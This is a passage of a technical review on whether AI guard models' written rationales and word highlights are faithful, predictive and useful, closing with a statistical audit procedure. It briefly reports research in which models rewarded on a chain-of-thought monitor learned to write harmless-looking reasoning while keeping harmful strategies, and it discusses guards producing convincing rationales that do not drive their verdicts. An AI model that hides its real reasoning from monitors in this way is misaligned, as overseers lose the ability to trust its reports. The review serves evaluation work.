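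The two papers probably disagree because the earlier one used a weak baseline. Differences in scoring don't explain the disagreement, since the released GuardReasoner-1B gets 82.05% with Na's scorer and 81.75% in Liu and colleagues' own report. Liu and colleagues' label-only baselines got worse as they got larger, falling from 74.7% to 72.7% to 67.5%. The largest scored only 56.6% at recognising refusals, while the same model trained on one of the four datasets scored 87.7%. Something probably went wrong when the researchers combined the datasets, and they credited the rationales with a gain that came from avoiding this problem.

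Na trained each model for a single pass through the data, and GuardReasoner's full procedure, with three passes and the preference stage, still did 0.63 points better than the verdict-only Llama. The result is convincing for the 1-billion-parameter model, but Na also extends it to 3-billion-parameter models without reporting a verdict-only model of that size on the same base.

The comparison shows that a guard can be accurate on these tests without writing a rationale, but not whether a guard that writes one uses it to reach its verdict. Two guards could be equally accurate even if only one relies on a written rationale, and introducing an error into that rationale could still lead that guard to the wrong verdict.

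### Whether stable verdicts make a rationale post-hoc

Na tested whether the reasoning guard uses its rationale by having it write new rationales for the same inputs. Only 5.08% of the verdicts changed. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise a harmful verdict at the end of the rationale. The probe's average confidence was about 0.67 near the beginning, in the middle and at the end. Na concludes that the guard reaches its verdict before writing the rationale, which only justifies it.

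*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) reports similar figures for images and text. It presents ResponseGuard, which checks a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence without writing a rationale. ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, against about 10 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL, the image version of GuardReasoner. When GuardReasoner-VL wrote five rationales per case, 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% of verdicts on images changed. Rationale length was almost unrelated to whether the verdict was right (a correlation of −0.03).

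ResponseGuard scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner-VL on harmful answers (F1 of 77.3% versus 76.6%) and lower on harmful requests (75.9% versus 78.7%). The guards differ in more than the rationale, and Na says the study is not a controlled test of what the rationale contributes.

Stable verdicts are weak evidence that the rationale doesn't affect the verdict, because reliable reasoning also gives stable verdicts. If a guard compares 400 with 90 five times and gets "unsafe" five times, the comparison may have decided the verdict each time. The low flip rate does show that GuardReasoner-VL repeats most of its errors from one run to the next. If each rationale erred independently with probability e, two runs would disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), and a rate of 2.5% would mean only about 1.3% errors, far fewer than the model makes. It might repeat errors because it decides before writing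 the rationale, or because it misreads the case in the same way each time.

The resampling test also doesn't measure whether a rationale is post-hoc in Na's sense, meaning that the final verdict nearly always matches the one the guard would have given without the rationale. Resampling compares final verdicts only with each other. If every rationale reversed the guard's initial verdict in the same direction, the flip rate would be zero even though the rationales had determined every verdict.

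Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a case in which the rationale reversed the guard's initial verdict. They trained Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data, cut the model's rationales off after each word and measured the probability of "unsafe" at that point. One user made a harmless request for a script for a YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and fell to almost zero while the rationale described a creative project. It then rose as the rationale turned to vulnerable people and scams, and reached 99% at the words "get-rich-quick schemes". The guard wrongly flagged the request, which it would have passed if the rationale had ended early.

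Chegini and colleagues report the same rise on average across the cases that their models wrongly flagged. The average is less informative than the single example because they chose cases that ended as "unsafe", where the score would tend to rise even if rationales moved it at random. But the accuracy figures show that the effect isn't confined to a few examples. The trained guard got 80.6% of cases right with a rationale and 76.9% when the researchers made it answer immediately, so at least 3.7% of its verdicts depended on whether it wrote one.

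Training seems to have created this dependence. Before training, the same Llama model did better without a rationale (80.0%) than with one (77.7%). Training on written reasoning raised the score with a rationale and lowered the score without one, which would be expected if the guard had come to make part of its decision while writing the rationale. The score without a rationale may also have fallen because the guard was never trained to answer immediately. Both explanations are compatible with Na's controlled comparison, in which the verdict-only model was trained separately and could learn to decide without writing a rationale.

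The probe results have several weaknesses. Na took the earliest reading after the rationale had begun, so it doesn't show what verdict the guard would have given beforehand. An average can also stay at 0.67 while individual cases move in opposite directions. Even a perfectly accurate early reading would show only that information about the verdict was present, not that the guard would have used it without the rationale.

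Na also argues from information theory that a rationale a guard generates from the case cannot contain information about the right verdict that the case lacks. This is true, but a rationale could still make the decision easier to compute. Most people need the written steps of a long division to get the answer, even though the steps contain no new information. Na accepts this possibility and relies on the measurements to rule it out for guards.

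Those measurements come from tests with familiar harm categories, where a guard can learn in training what a harmful request looks like. An operator's rule, however, often requires the guard to find a condition in the policy and compare it with a fact in the case. On the crossed regulatory cases that Sadhu and colleagues wrote, a general model got 0% of the sets completely right when it answered immediately and 74.4% when it reasoned first. Na also expects reasoning to help with multi-step policies and rules that build on one another. Barez and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can be more faithful when the task is too hard to do without it.

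On familiar categories, then, a developer can leave out the rationale with little or no loss of accuracy, and the rationale may often have no effect on the verdict. Na's results don't establish whether this holds for a policy-conditioned guard, because neither study tested one or changed the content of a rationale to see whether the verdict changed with it. The rationale's effect may also vary within a single log. The same guard might need to write out the comparison to judge a 95-day-old record against a 90-day limit, but recognise an obvious threat without a rationale.

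### Why reasoning makes a guard's score less useful

A rationale can also affect a guard's confidence, which matters to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of permitted items, then measured how many violations it caught. They tested safety classification and hallucination detection, in which a model checks whether an answer is supported by its source documents. The table compares each model's results, in per cent, with and without written reasoning.

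| Model and task | Accuracy, with | Accuracy, without | Recall at 1%, with | Recall at 1%, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B trained on GuardReasoner's data, safety | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), safety | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 50 of them violations, the guard in the top row would at these rates catch 20 violations without reasoning and 7 with it. It would wrongly flag nine or ten permitted messages either way. An operator who looked only at accuracy would choose to use reasoning, even though it misses more violations.

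Recall falls because the score after a rationale no longer measures how doubtful the case is. Once the text has concluded that a message is dangerous, "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the conclusion was right. The guard's overall probability for a case is an average over all the rationales it might write:

p(unsafe | case) = sum over r of p(r | case) × p(unsafe | case, r)

Suppose 30% of the possible rationales for a borderline message conclude that it is unsafe, and that the score is 0.99 after those and 0.01 after the rest. The average is about 0.30, which reflects the uncertainty fairly. But a single run produces only one rationale, so the score is either 0.99 or 0.01. A safe message that scores 0.99 ranks alongside the clearest violations, and the operator can exclude it only by setting the threshold so high that many real violations are excluded too.

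The measured scores fit this account. The Llama guard wrongly flagged 15.3% of permitted content at its normal threshold, and most of its scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were practically 0 or 1. Averaging over several rationales would restore some intermediate scores, but not many if the guard repeats its mistakes, as the resampling results suggest it does.

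This finding is also evidence that rationales affect the verdict. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the guard's scores rank the cases. That ranking would stay the same if the rationale had no influence, or if it only made the guard more certain of its first impression by the same rule in every case. Recall fell by almost two thirds, so the rationale must have changed the ranking.

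Chegini and colleagues tried several remedies. Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it worked well for detecting hallucinations. For QwQ-32B, this raised recall at the 1% limit to 58.0%, higher than either run alone, while accuracy stayed the same as with reasoning. They did not report this test for safety classification. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked badly. On several datasets, the model then caught no violations at the 1% limit.

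An operator could therefore take the score from an immediate verdict and use the rationale only for the log. But the logged rationale would then have had no influence on the verdict.

### Text reconstructed from hidden reasoning

Some guards reason without writing the reasoning down. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) presents CoLaGuard, which is first trained on GuardReasoner's written rationales. Training then replaces the written steps, one at a time, with hidden steps in which the model feeds its internal state back to itself. The finished guard takes six hidden steps and outputs only the verdict. It matches GuardReasoner's average F1 and is 12.9 times faster, but it leaves an operator no rationale to log. LPG reasons in a similar way but cites a rule.

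*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which is meant to fill this gap by producing a text on request. LR-GUARD is based on a larger procedure, ARBITER, which writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then weighs the two. LR-GUARD replaces these texts with 32 special tokens placed after the prompt: eight for the safe reading, eight for the unsafe one and sixteen for weighing them. The model processes them all in one pass and returns a verdict, along with the words that make the prompt unsafe.

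If someone asks for the reasoning, an add-on to the same model reads the stored internal states and writes out the three stages. Islam and colleagues trained the add-on together with the guard to reproduce what ARBITER had written about the same prompt. LR-GUARD takes about half a second per prompt without this text and 2.8 seconds with it, compared with 9.8 seconds for ARBITER.

The reconstructed text cannot have produced the verdict, because LR-GUARD writes it afterwards and never feeds it back. It could still correctly describe the hidden reasoning that did. Islam and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the 32 positions with states from another prompt. The guard's confidence in the right label generally fell if the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average if it had the same label. This is some evidence that the hidden states influence the verdict, but the experiment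 doesn't test whether the text describes them.

The human evaluation doesn't test this either. One annotator compared the reconstructed text with ARBITER's for 100 prompts, and all three stages kept their meaning in 72% of cases. This similarity shows that the add-on learned to imitate a different system, which may have reached the same label in another way. The reconstructed conclusion agreed with LR-GUARD's own label in 85% of cases. In the other 15%, the text didn't support the verdict it was supposed to explain, though with a sample of 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

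Two features of the design make the text harder to trust. The add-on can read the stored states of the prompt as well as those of the 32 special tokens, so it could compose a plausible argument from the prompt alone. Also, when ARBITER had the wrong label, Islam and colleagues reduced its influence on the hidden reasoning, but they don't describe doing the same for the text. The add-on may have learned to repeat ARBITER's mistaken conclusions while the guard learned the right verdicts.

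In the design's favour, the training signal from the text also shapes the hidden states, so the states that affect the verdict have to carry information about the argument. Researchers could test how much this helps with a further swap, replacing the states at the 32 positions while keeping the prompt's own states. If the text describes the hidden reasoning, it should change along with the verdict. If only the verdict changes, the text comes from the prompt. Until someone has shown that the text follows the hidden states, an operator should log the text as a justification written after the verdict.

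### Training that rewards the rationale

Developers could try to make rationales faithful by rewarding good ones, but the result depends on what earns the reward. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss-safeguard for its labels and put no direct pressure on the content of its reasoning. Such a reward can improve the reasoning only where that helps the model reach the right label. This sometimes makes models more open about what influenced them, though not completely. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, mentioned hints in its prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3.

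Rewarding a guard for how its rationale reads is riskier. Suppose a second model scores each rationale on whether it names the right rule and makes a clear comparison. A guard that flags every case about a former customer could get full marks by learning to add "400 days exceeds the limit of 90", which would make its log more convincing without changing its decisions. The score would then be poor evidence of faithfulness, because the guard was trained to raise it.

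In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers rewarded general models partly on a monitor's assessment of their chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to use harmful strategies. Other researchers penalised inconsistencies between reasoning and answer during training. This partly helped, but on complex problems the models often returned to plausible explanations that had not determined the answer.

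A developer could instead reward the dependence that the causal tests measure. Training would include rationales with an altered step, such as a limit of 500 in place of 90, and the guard would earn the reward only if its verdict followed the altered text. This would tie the verdict to the logged rationale, but a guard that misread the limit in its rationale would no longer correct the error by rereading the policy. An auditor could find the error by comparing the logged limit with the policy, but only after the wrong verdict had taken effect.

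## Whether the explanation predicts the guard's verdict on changed content

An explanation is predictive if it helps someone predict the guard's verdict on a similar case, such as a record kept for 60 days instead of 400. To test this, a researcher changes the case and keeps the rule fixed, the reverse of the test for rule blindness.

An explanation can predict verdicts well without being causally faithful. For example, a company's database might mark every record "expired" after 90 days, and the guard might flag any record with that mark but cite the record's age in its explanation. A reader who believes the explanation will predict nearly every verdict correctly, even though the guard relies on the mark. Only an unusual case, such as a 30-day-old record marked "expired" by mistake, would reveal the error. The result of a prediction test therefore depends on which cases the researcher chooses.

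Even when a guard's verdicts always follow from its rationales, reading one rationale won't help anyone predict the verdict on a nearly identical case if the guard writes a quite different rationale for that case.

### Guards that highlight words

Some guards explain a verdict by highlighting words in the prompt. The simplest prediction from such an explanation is that removing those words will change the verdict. LEG, the small guard with one classifier for the prompt and another for its words, learned which words to highlight from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each training prompt was safe and why it was unsafe, and had it list the words responsible. Because language models tend to accept the assumption in a question, the researchers used the answers only if GPT-4o-mini accepted the true assumption and rejected the false one, and they kept only the words that appeared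 in both answers.

LEG uses one classifier for the verdict and another for the highlighted words, and neither takes the other's output as input. The highlighted words are therefore a separate prediction, which LEG learned to make from another model's labels of unsafe words.

ARBITER, the 8-billion-parameter guard from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), writes an argument for each verdict and a comparison of the two. It then writes its label, followed by a list of phrases copied from the prompt. The phrases cannot have produced the label because they come after it. The comparison comes before the label and might have produced it, but two annotators who read 200 outputs found that the comparison disagreed with the label in about 15% of them.

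On AEGIS2.0, a public set of labelled prompts, the words that LEG's largest version highlights match the reference words with an F1 of 79.6%. SHAP, a general method that estimates how much each word affects a classifier's score, reaches 45.9%. The reference words come from the same GPT-4o-mini procedure that LEG was trained to imitate, and SHAP had no such training, so the comparison shows which method agrees more with GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu take the result as evidence that their explanations are better, but SHAP could still describe its own classifier more accurately.

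### Deleting the highlighted words

Researchers can test a highlight by deleting the highlighted words, or by keeping only those words. Write p(x) for the probability of "unsafe" that the guard gives to prompt x, and h for the highlighted words. The two measures are:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without h)

sufficiency gap = p(x) − p(h alone)

If the guard relied on the highlighted words, comprehensiveness should be large, because the guard loses confidence without them. If those words were also enough for the verdict, the sufficiency gap should be small. An example is the prompt "She is away until Sunday. How do I pick the lock on her door?" with "pick the lock" highlighted. The scores below are invented.

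| Text the guard receives | Probability of "unsafe" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 0.98 | – |
| Without "pick the lock" | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Only "pick the lock" | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Without "away until Sunday" | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The last row is a control. Deleting any three words might lower a guard's score, so the drop of 0.77 is informative only because deleting three other words barely changes the score.

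The tests in both papers delete words, and neither keeps only the highlighted words or includes a control. Islam and Surdeanu masked up to three of the words LEG had highlighted most confidently and measured how well it still classified the prompts. The table gives the F1 (in per cent) of the largest version of LEG on test prompts from the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
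|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

For ARBITER, Islam and colleagues measured the drop in probability on unsafe prompts that it had correctly flagged. On AEGIS2.0, the average probability of "unsafe" began close to 1. It fell to 0.542 without the first highlighted phrase, 0.289 without the first two, 0.217 without the first three and 0.192 without any of them. The summary score is the average of the four drops:

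(0.458 + 0.711 + 0.783 + 0.808) / 4 = 0.690

This score ranged from 0.296 to 0.699 over nine combinations of training and test data. It was lowest for the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix, where the probability still averaged 0.561 after the researchers deleted every highlighted phrase. A guard that reasons before answering usually gives probabilities near 0 or 1, so ARBITER probably still flagged more than half of those prompts. WildGuardMix was also the dataset where masking affected LEG least. On such prompts, both guards evidently respond to much that they don't highlight.

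Both papers conclude that the highlights are faithful. The large drops show that the highlighted words matter, but deleting the harmful part of a prompt usually makes it harmless. For example, "How to kill someone?" becomes "How to?", which any competent guard would pass, even one that had highlighted nothing. The test would show that LEG's highlights describe LEG in particular only if deleting them lowered LEG's score more than deleting the words another guard highlighted. The ARBITER test also leaves out false alarms, where an operator most needs to know what the guard reacted to.

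Like edits to a rationale, deletion can produce unnatural text, which can itself change the verdict. Without "kill", the example reads "How to someone?" In the retention case, deleting "400 days" leaves "The agent kept the record for", which has no correct verdict because it no longer gives a period. Replacing "400 days" with "60 days" keeps the sentence natural and gives it a correct verdict.

A highlight shows that the period matters but not where the limit lies, so a reader couldn't use it to predict whether the guard would pass the record at 60 days or flag it at 95. A written explanation can state the limit. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a way to compare the two forms on models that answer questions. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation is either a rationale or a description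 in words of what most influenced the answer.

### How much written explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. It gave 18 general models short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.

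For most tasks, the similar cases were real entries from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Mayne and colleagues chose real entries because artificial edits can produce cases that make no sense. When they applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

They measure the benefit as a share of the greatest possible improvement, which they call the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

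NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The score is negative when explanations mislead predictors more often than they help them.

The explanations of all 18 models improved prediction, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11 to 37%. The benefit ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Randomness in the models' answers explains some of the shortfall from 100%. Repeated runs showed that even perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's usual answers would give an NSG of only 78%. Its measured NSG was 36%, so most of its shortfall has other causes.

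Explanations misled every predictor in about 6 to 9% of cases for the larger models and 13 to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who trusted the explanation would have expected it to continue straight again, and would not have suspected that gender affected the choice.

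Better prediction doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's own process, because any sensible explanation of the same answer might help. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG as a percentage.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
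| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, and the differences are statistically clear. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from a model with no access to how the decision was made gave 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors was reasoning that another capable model could supply from the case and the answer alone. If a guard's rationales predict its verdicts well, an auditor can use them to anticipate its behaviour, but still has little evidence that they describe how it reached those verdicts.

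### Whether this carries over to guards

A guard's task resembles these tests in that the guard also gives one of two answers and often has to weigh a few facts. The main difference is that the guard has a written policy. The models in the study received no rule for deciding who had heart disease, so an explanation could reveal the criteria they used. A guard's policy already states the criteria, so an explanation can add only what the policy leaves open or the guard gets wrong. For example, it might reveal that the guard counts the 90 days from a customer's last purchase instead of from the end of the contract.

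This also makes the gain harder to measure. If predictors who have the policy are already right in 950 of 1,000 cases, an explanation that corrects ten of the remaining 50 has an NSG of 20%, and a handful of chance errors could double that figure or reduce it to zero.

The result may not hold for free text either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations on open-ended prompts where models had made mistakes or behaved unusually. Explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help any of five predictors. After further training, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour were often wrong. Guards classify free text, and auditors tend to look at verdicts that seem mistaken, so this test may be closer to an audit than the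 one on tables of patients and employees.

All of these predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people as well. Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive, but neither study tested guard models.

### Advice to someone whose request was refused

When a system refuses a person's request, that person needs to know what to change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model given the rules and the application, cited only the assets in its explanation of the refusal. That explanation is true and cites the correct regulation, but if the family acts on it and reapplies,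 the agency will refuse again because of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would get the request allowed, without changing what the person is asking for. Let R₁, R₂, … R_k be the separate reasons for the refusal, each a smallest set of facts that is enough to refuse the request. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and that the person could change without asking for something else. Then:

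the explanation is valid if and only if C contains at least one fact from every R

In the housing case, the reasons are {assets} and {home}. An explanation that cites only the assets fails because it leaves out {home}, while one that cites both succeeds. A single cited fact is enough only if all the reasons share it. For example, if two rules both refuse an edit because the user isn't a team member, neither will refuse it once the user joins the team.

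Arunkumar could check this exactly because ordinary programs made the decisions and the language models only explained them. He wrote simplified versions of seven real rule systems, covering food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to software. Each had few enough combinations of facts (576 to 5,376) for a computer to try them all. In six of the seven, no single correct reason was enough on its own in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons.

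Twenty models then explained a sample of refusals in two to four sentences for an audit log. The table shows the percentage of valid explanations by number of separate reasons.

| Separate reasons | 11 small open models | Same models, asked to name every rule | 4 open models, reasoning first | 5 Claude and GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 33 | 71 | 92 | 98 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 43 | 76 | 84 |

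Larger models and models that reason before answering do much better, but they also fail more often when a refusal has more reasons. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for every rule that caused the refusal helped the small models a great deal, but asking three of them what the person would need to change did not.

These figures are generous, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the cited facts would get the request allowed, even a change that isn't in the explanation. Arunkumar also extracted the specific changes proposed in the explanations and reran the rules with them. When he asked three small models for advice, the changes they proposed got the request allowed in only 17 to 21% of cases, although 25 to 34% of the explanations were valid. When 13 models wrote advice for the person whose request was refused, with no length limit, the advice worked in 8 to 56%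 of cases.

A language model identified the cited facts in each explanation, which adds some error. In a sample of 200 explanations, replacing the model's labels with one person's gave the same result for 95%. The refusals came from equally weighted combinations of facts, so the study can't show how often real applicants have several reasons for refusal at once.

### Language models as graders of explanations

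Companies that cannot compute the right answer often ask another language model to grade explanations. Arunkumar tested three such judges on 2,800 explanations of refusals. Each judge gave two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether the stated reasons were true and one for whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed. The AUROC columns show how well each rating separated valid explanations from invalid ones.

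| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, would it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

All three judges approved of most explanations when asked about the reasons given, and their ratings identified useful advice barely better than guessing. This is largely because of the question they were asked, since an explanation can give a true reason and still leave out another. The judges also answered that question poorly, as their ratings hardly distinguished explanations that named a rule the system had applied from those that didn't (AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56).

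When judging whether the advice would work, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B agreed closely with the exact check, while Qwen3.8-27B remained unreliable. Without that check, nobody could have known which judges to trust. ConsisGuard's consistency score of 9.4 out of 10 also came from a language model, so it could be high even if some explanations name one broken rule and omit three others.

Arunkumar did not test guard models, but a message can also break several rules at once, so a user who fixes only the violation the guard cites may find the message blocked again. The ARBITER deletion test roughly checks for this by removing everything the guard cited and asking for a new verdict. The average probability of "unsafe" afterwards was between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. If most of the individual probabilities were close to 0 or 1, the guard would still have blocked the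 prompt in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

Advice that works is not always desirable for a guard, though. The housing family keeps its goal and changes its circumstances, as the rules intend. But an accurate list of the words that triggered a refusal would help someone who asks for help breaking into a house to reword the request without changing the goal. Arunkumar raises a similar concern about access controls, where a full list of reasons can help an attacker probe the policy.

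## How to audit a guard against its rules

To audit a guard model against its rules, an auditor changes one thing at a time (the rule, its wording or the case) and counts how often the verdict changes or stays the same as it should. She can't do this with the log alone, so she must be able to run the guard on her own cases and policies.

### Fixing the guard and labelling the cases

The auditor starts by recording what she is testing: the model version, the full text of the policy, the threshold, and the prompt, including whether it asks for the explanation before or after the verdict. If the guard reasons in writing, she may also need to record its reasoning effort. Developers can set gpt-oss-safeguard's to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's user guide, so an audit at "high" is weak evidence about a guard that the operator runs at "low" to save money. Before testing, she also writes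 down which results would count as a failure. Otherwise the operator could look at the results and then choose a standard that the guard meets.

The auditor needs cases from the operator's real traffic to see how the guard performs in ordinary use. She also needs cases written for the test, because real traffic rarely contains two records that differ in a single fact. She leaves out any case used to set the threshold.

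At least three people label each case independently, one rule at a time, without seeing the guard's verdict or explanation. They note which rules the case breaks and which facts decide it. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's record on day 80 but left a backup copy in place for a year. Two people label this a violation of the 90-day rule, and the third thinks backups don't count. If the auditors recorded only the majority label, "violation", their records wouldn't show that the policy is unclear about backups.

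Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that a model's agreement with human labels is weak evidence if people did not produce those labels consistently. They cite research in which uncertainty among the human labellers made a model's agreement with them look better than it was. The auditor should therefore keep all three labels and report results on disputed cases separately. If many disputes concern the same phrase, the company should clarify the rule before the auditor tests the guard. OpenAI's guide recommends sending ambiguous situations to a person, so the right output for some disputed cases may be a referral instead of "safe" or "unsafe".

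Raw agreement can make labellers look more consistent than they are. If two people each label 90% of cases as permitted, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two people agree on 95% of cases, κ is 0.13 / 0.18, or 0.72. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

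### Running the tests

Before judging the guard, the auditor runs baselines without access to the rule, such as a word-count model and the guard with the rule deleted. If a baseline is nearly as accurate as the guard on a set of cases, the auditor needs different cases to test whether the guard applies the rule. In a crossed set, each of two rules forbids the case that the other allows, so a baseline that gives a verdict on every case should get exactly half right. A higher score means the test has a fault, such as a label left in the text.

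She then makes the following changes to a case in which an agent has kept a customer's record for 400 days.

| What changes | Example | Right verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's meaning | The limit rises from 90 to 500 days | Safe |
| The rule's wording | "No one may keep customer data for more than 90 days" | Unsafe |
| Nothing | The guard runs again on the identical prompt | Unsafe |
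| A decisive fact | The record is 60 days old | Safe |
| An irrelevant fact | The customer has a different name | Unsafe |

When an auditor reverses a rule, she counts the pair as a success only if the guard's verdicts are right under both the original rule and the reversed one. Some of the reversed rules should contain no numbers, so that she can tell a guard that ignores rules from one that is bad at arithmetic.

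A model other than the guard can write the rewordings, but people have to confirm that the meaning is the same. To separate the effect of wording from jitter, the auditor compares a run under the original wording with a run under the new wording, and then with a second run under the original. The difference between the two flip rates is the effect of the wording. She doesn't need many reruns. When Weng and colleagues doubled theirs from three to six, their estimates of jitter moved by at most 0.4 points.

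Software can do part of the agreement check by confirming that the cited rule exists and that any number in the explanation appears in the rule or the case. People should read a random sample of explanations to judge whether the verdict follows from each one, because language models that grade explanations may approve nearly all of them.

Finally, the auditor asks two people to predict the guard's verdict on several altered versions of a case. Both see the rule and the original case, but only one sees the guard's explanation. The auditor then compares how often each person predicts correctly.

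The auditor repeats the audit after any change to the model, the policy, the threshold or the prompt. When the company edits one rule, she can focus on that rule and the rules that interact with it, but should also rerun a sample of unrelated cases, because an added rule can affect those cases too. If an outside provider hosts the guard, she should rerun a fixed set of cases at regular intervals, since the provider may change the model without announcing it.

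### A worked audit of the 90-day rule

Suppose the company's policy requires staff and software to delete customer data within 90 days and supplier data within 500. The auditor writes a second policy that swaps the two limits. She prepares 200 cases about customer records and 200 about supplier records, each kept for 91 to 499 days, and runs the guard on every case under both policies. This gives 400 reversal pairs, with the following invented results.

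| Guard's verdicts | Customer records | Supplier records |
|---|---|---|
| Right under both policies | 150 | 150 |
| "Unsafe" under both | 40 | 40 |
| "Safe" under both | 10 | 10 |

The verdict changed as it should in 300 of the 400 pairs, or 75%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, with p for the observed share and n for the number of pairs, gives:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.042

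The true rate on cases like these is therefore probably between 71% and 79%.

Under the company's real policy, the guard correctly flagged 190 of the 200 customer records. Someone who checked only the results under that policy would find it 95% accurate. But the guard would also have flagged 40 of those 190 records under a 500-day limit, so about one in five of its correct flags did not depend on the limit.

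For the rewording test, the auditor runs all 400 cases once more under the original policy and once under a reworded one. The rewording changes 36 verdicts (9%), and the identical rerun changes 20 (5%), so the effect of wording is about 4 points. If she treats the two counts as independent, the margin of error is 3.5 points, and the effect could be from 0.5 to 7.5 points. With 200 cases the margin would be 5 points, so she couldn't rule out that wording had no effect.

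She also checks the cited rule in 300 of the guard's correct flags and finds no wrong citations. The guard may still sometimes cite the wrong rule. If it did so at a rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 flags would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 1%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a check of n flags finds no errors, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

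The next table shows how these figures would change with the number of cases, if the observed rates stayed the same.

| Cases | Margin around 75% | Margin around the 4-point wording effect | Upper bound after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points | ±7.1 points | 3.0% |
| 400 | ±4.2 points | ±3.5 points | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | ±2.1 points | ±1.8 points | 0.2% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. When planning their study, Weng and colleagues similarly calculated that 300 cases, each judged under several rewordings, would give them a better than 85% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and that 200 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point effect.

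All of these margins assume that the cases are unrelated. If the auditor had written 40 templates and made ten cases from each by changing the record's age, the guard would tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. With m cases per template and a correlation of ρ between results from the same template, the 400 cases carry only as much information as this many unrelated ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

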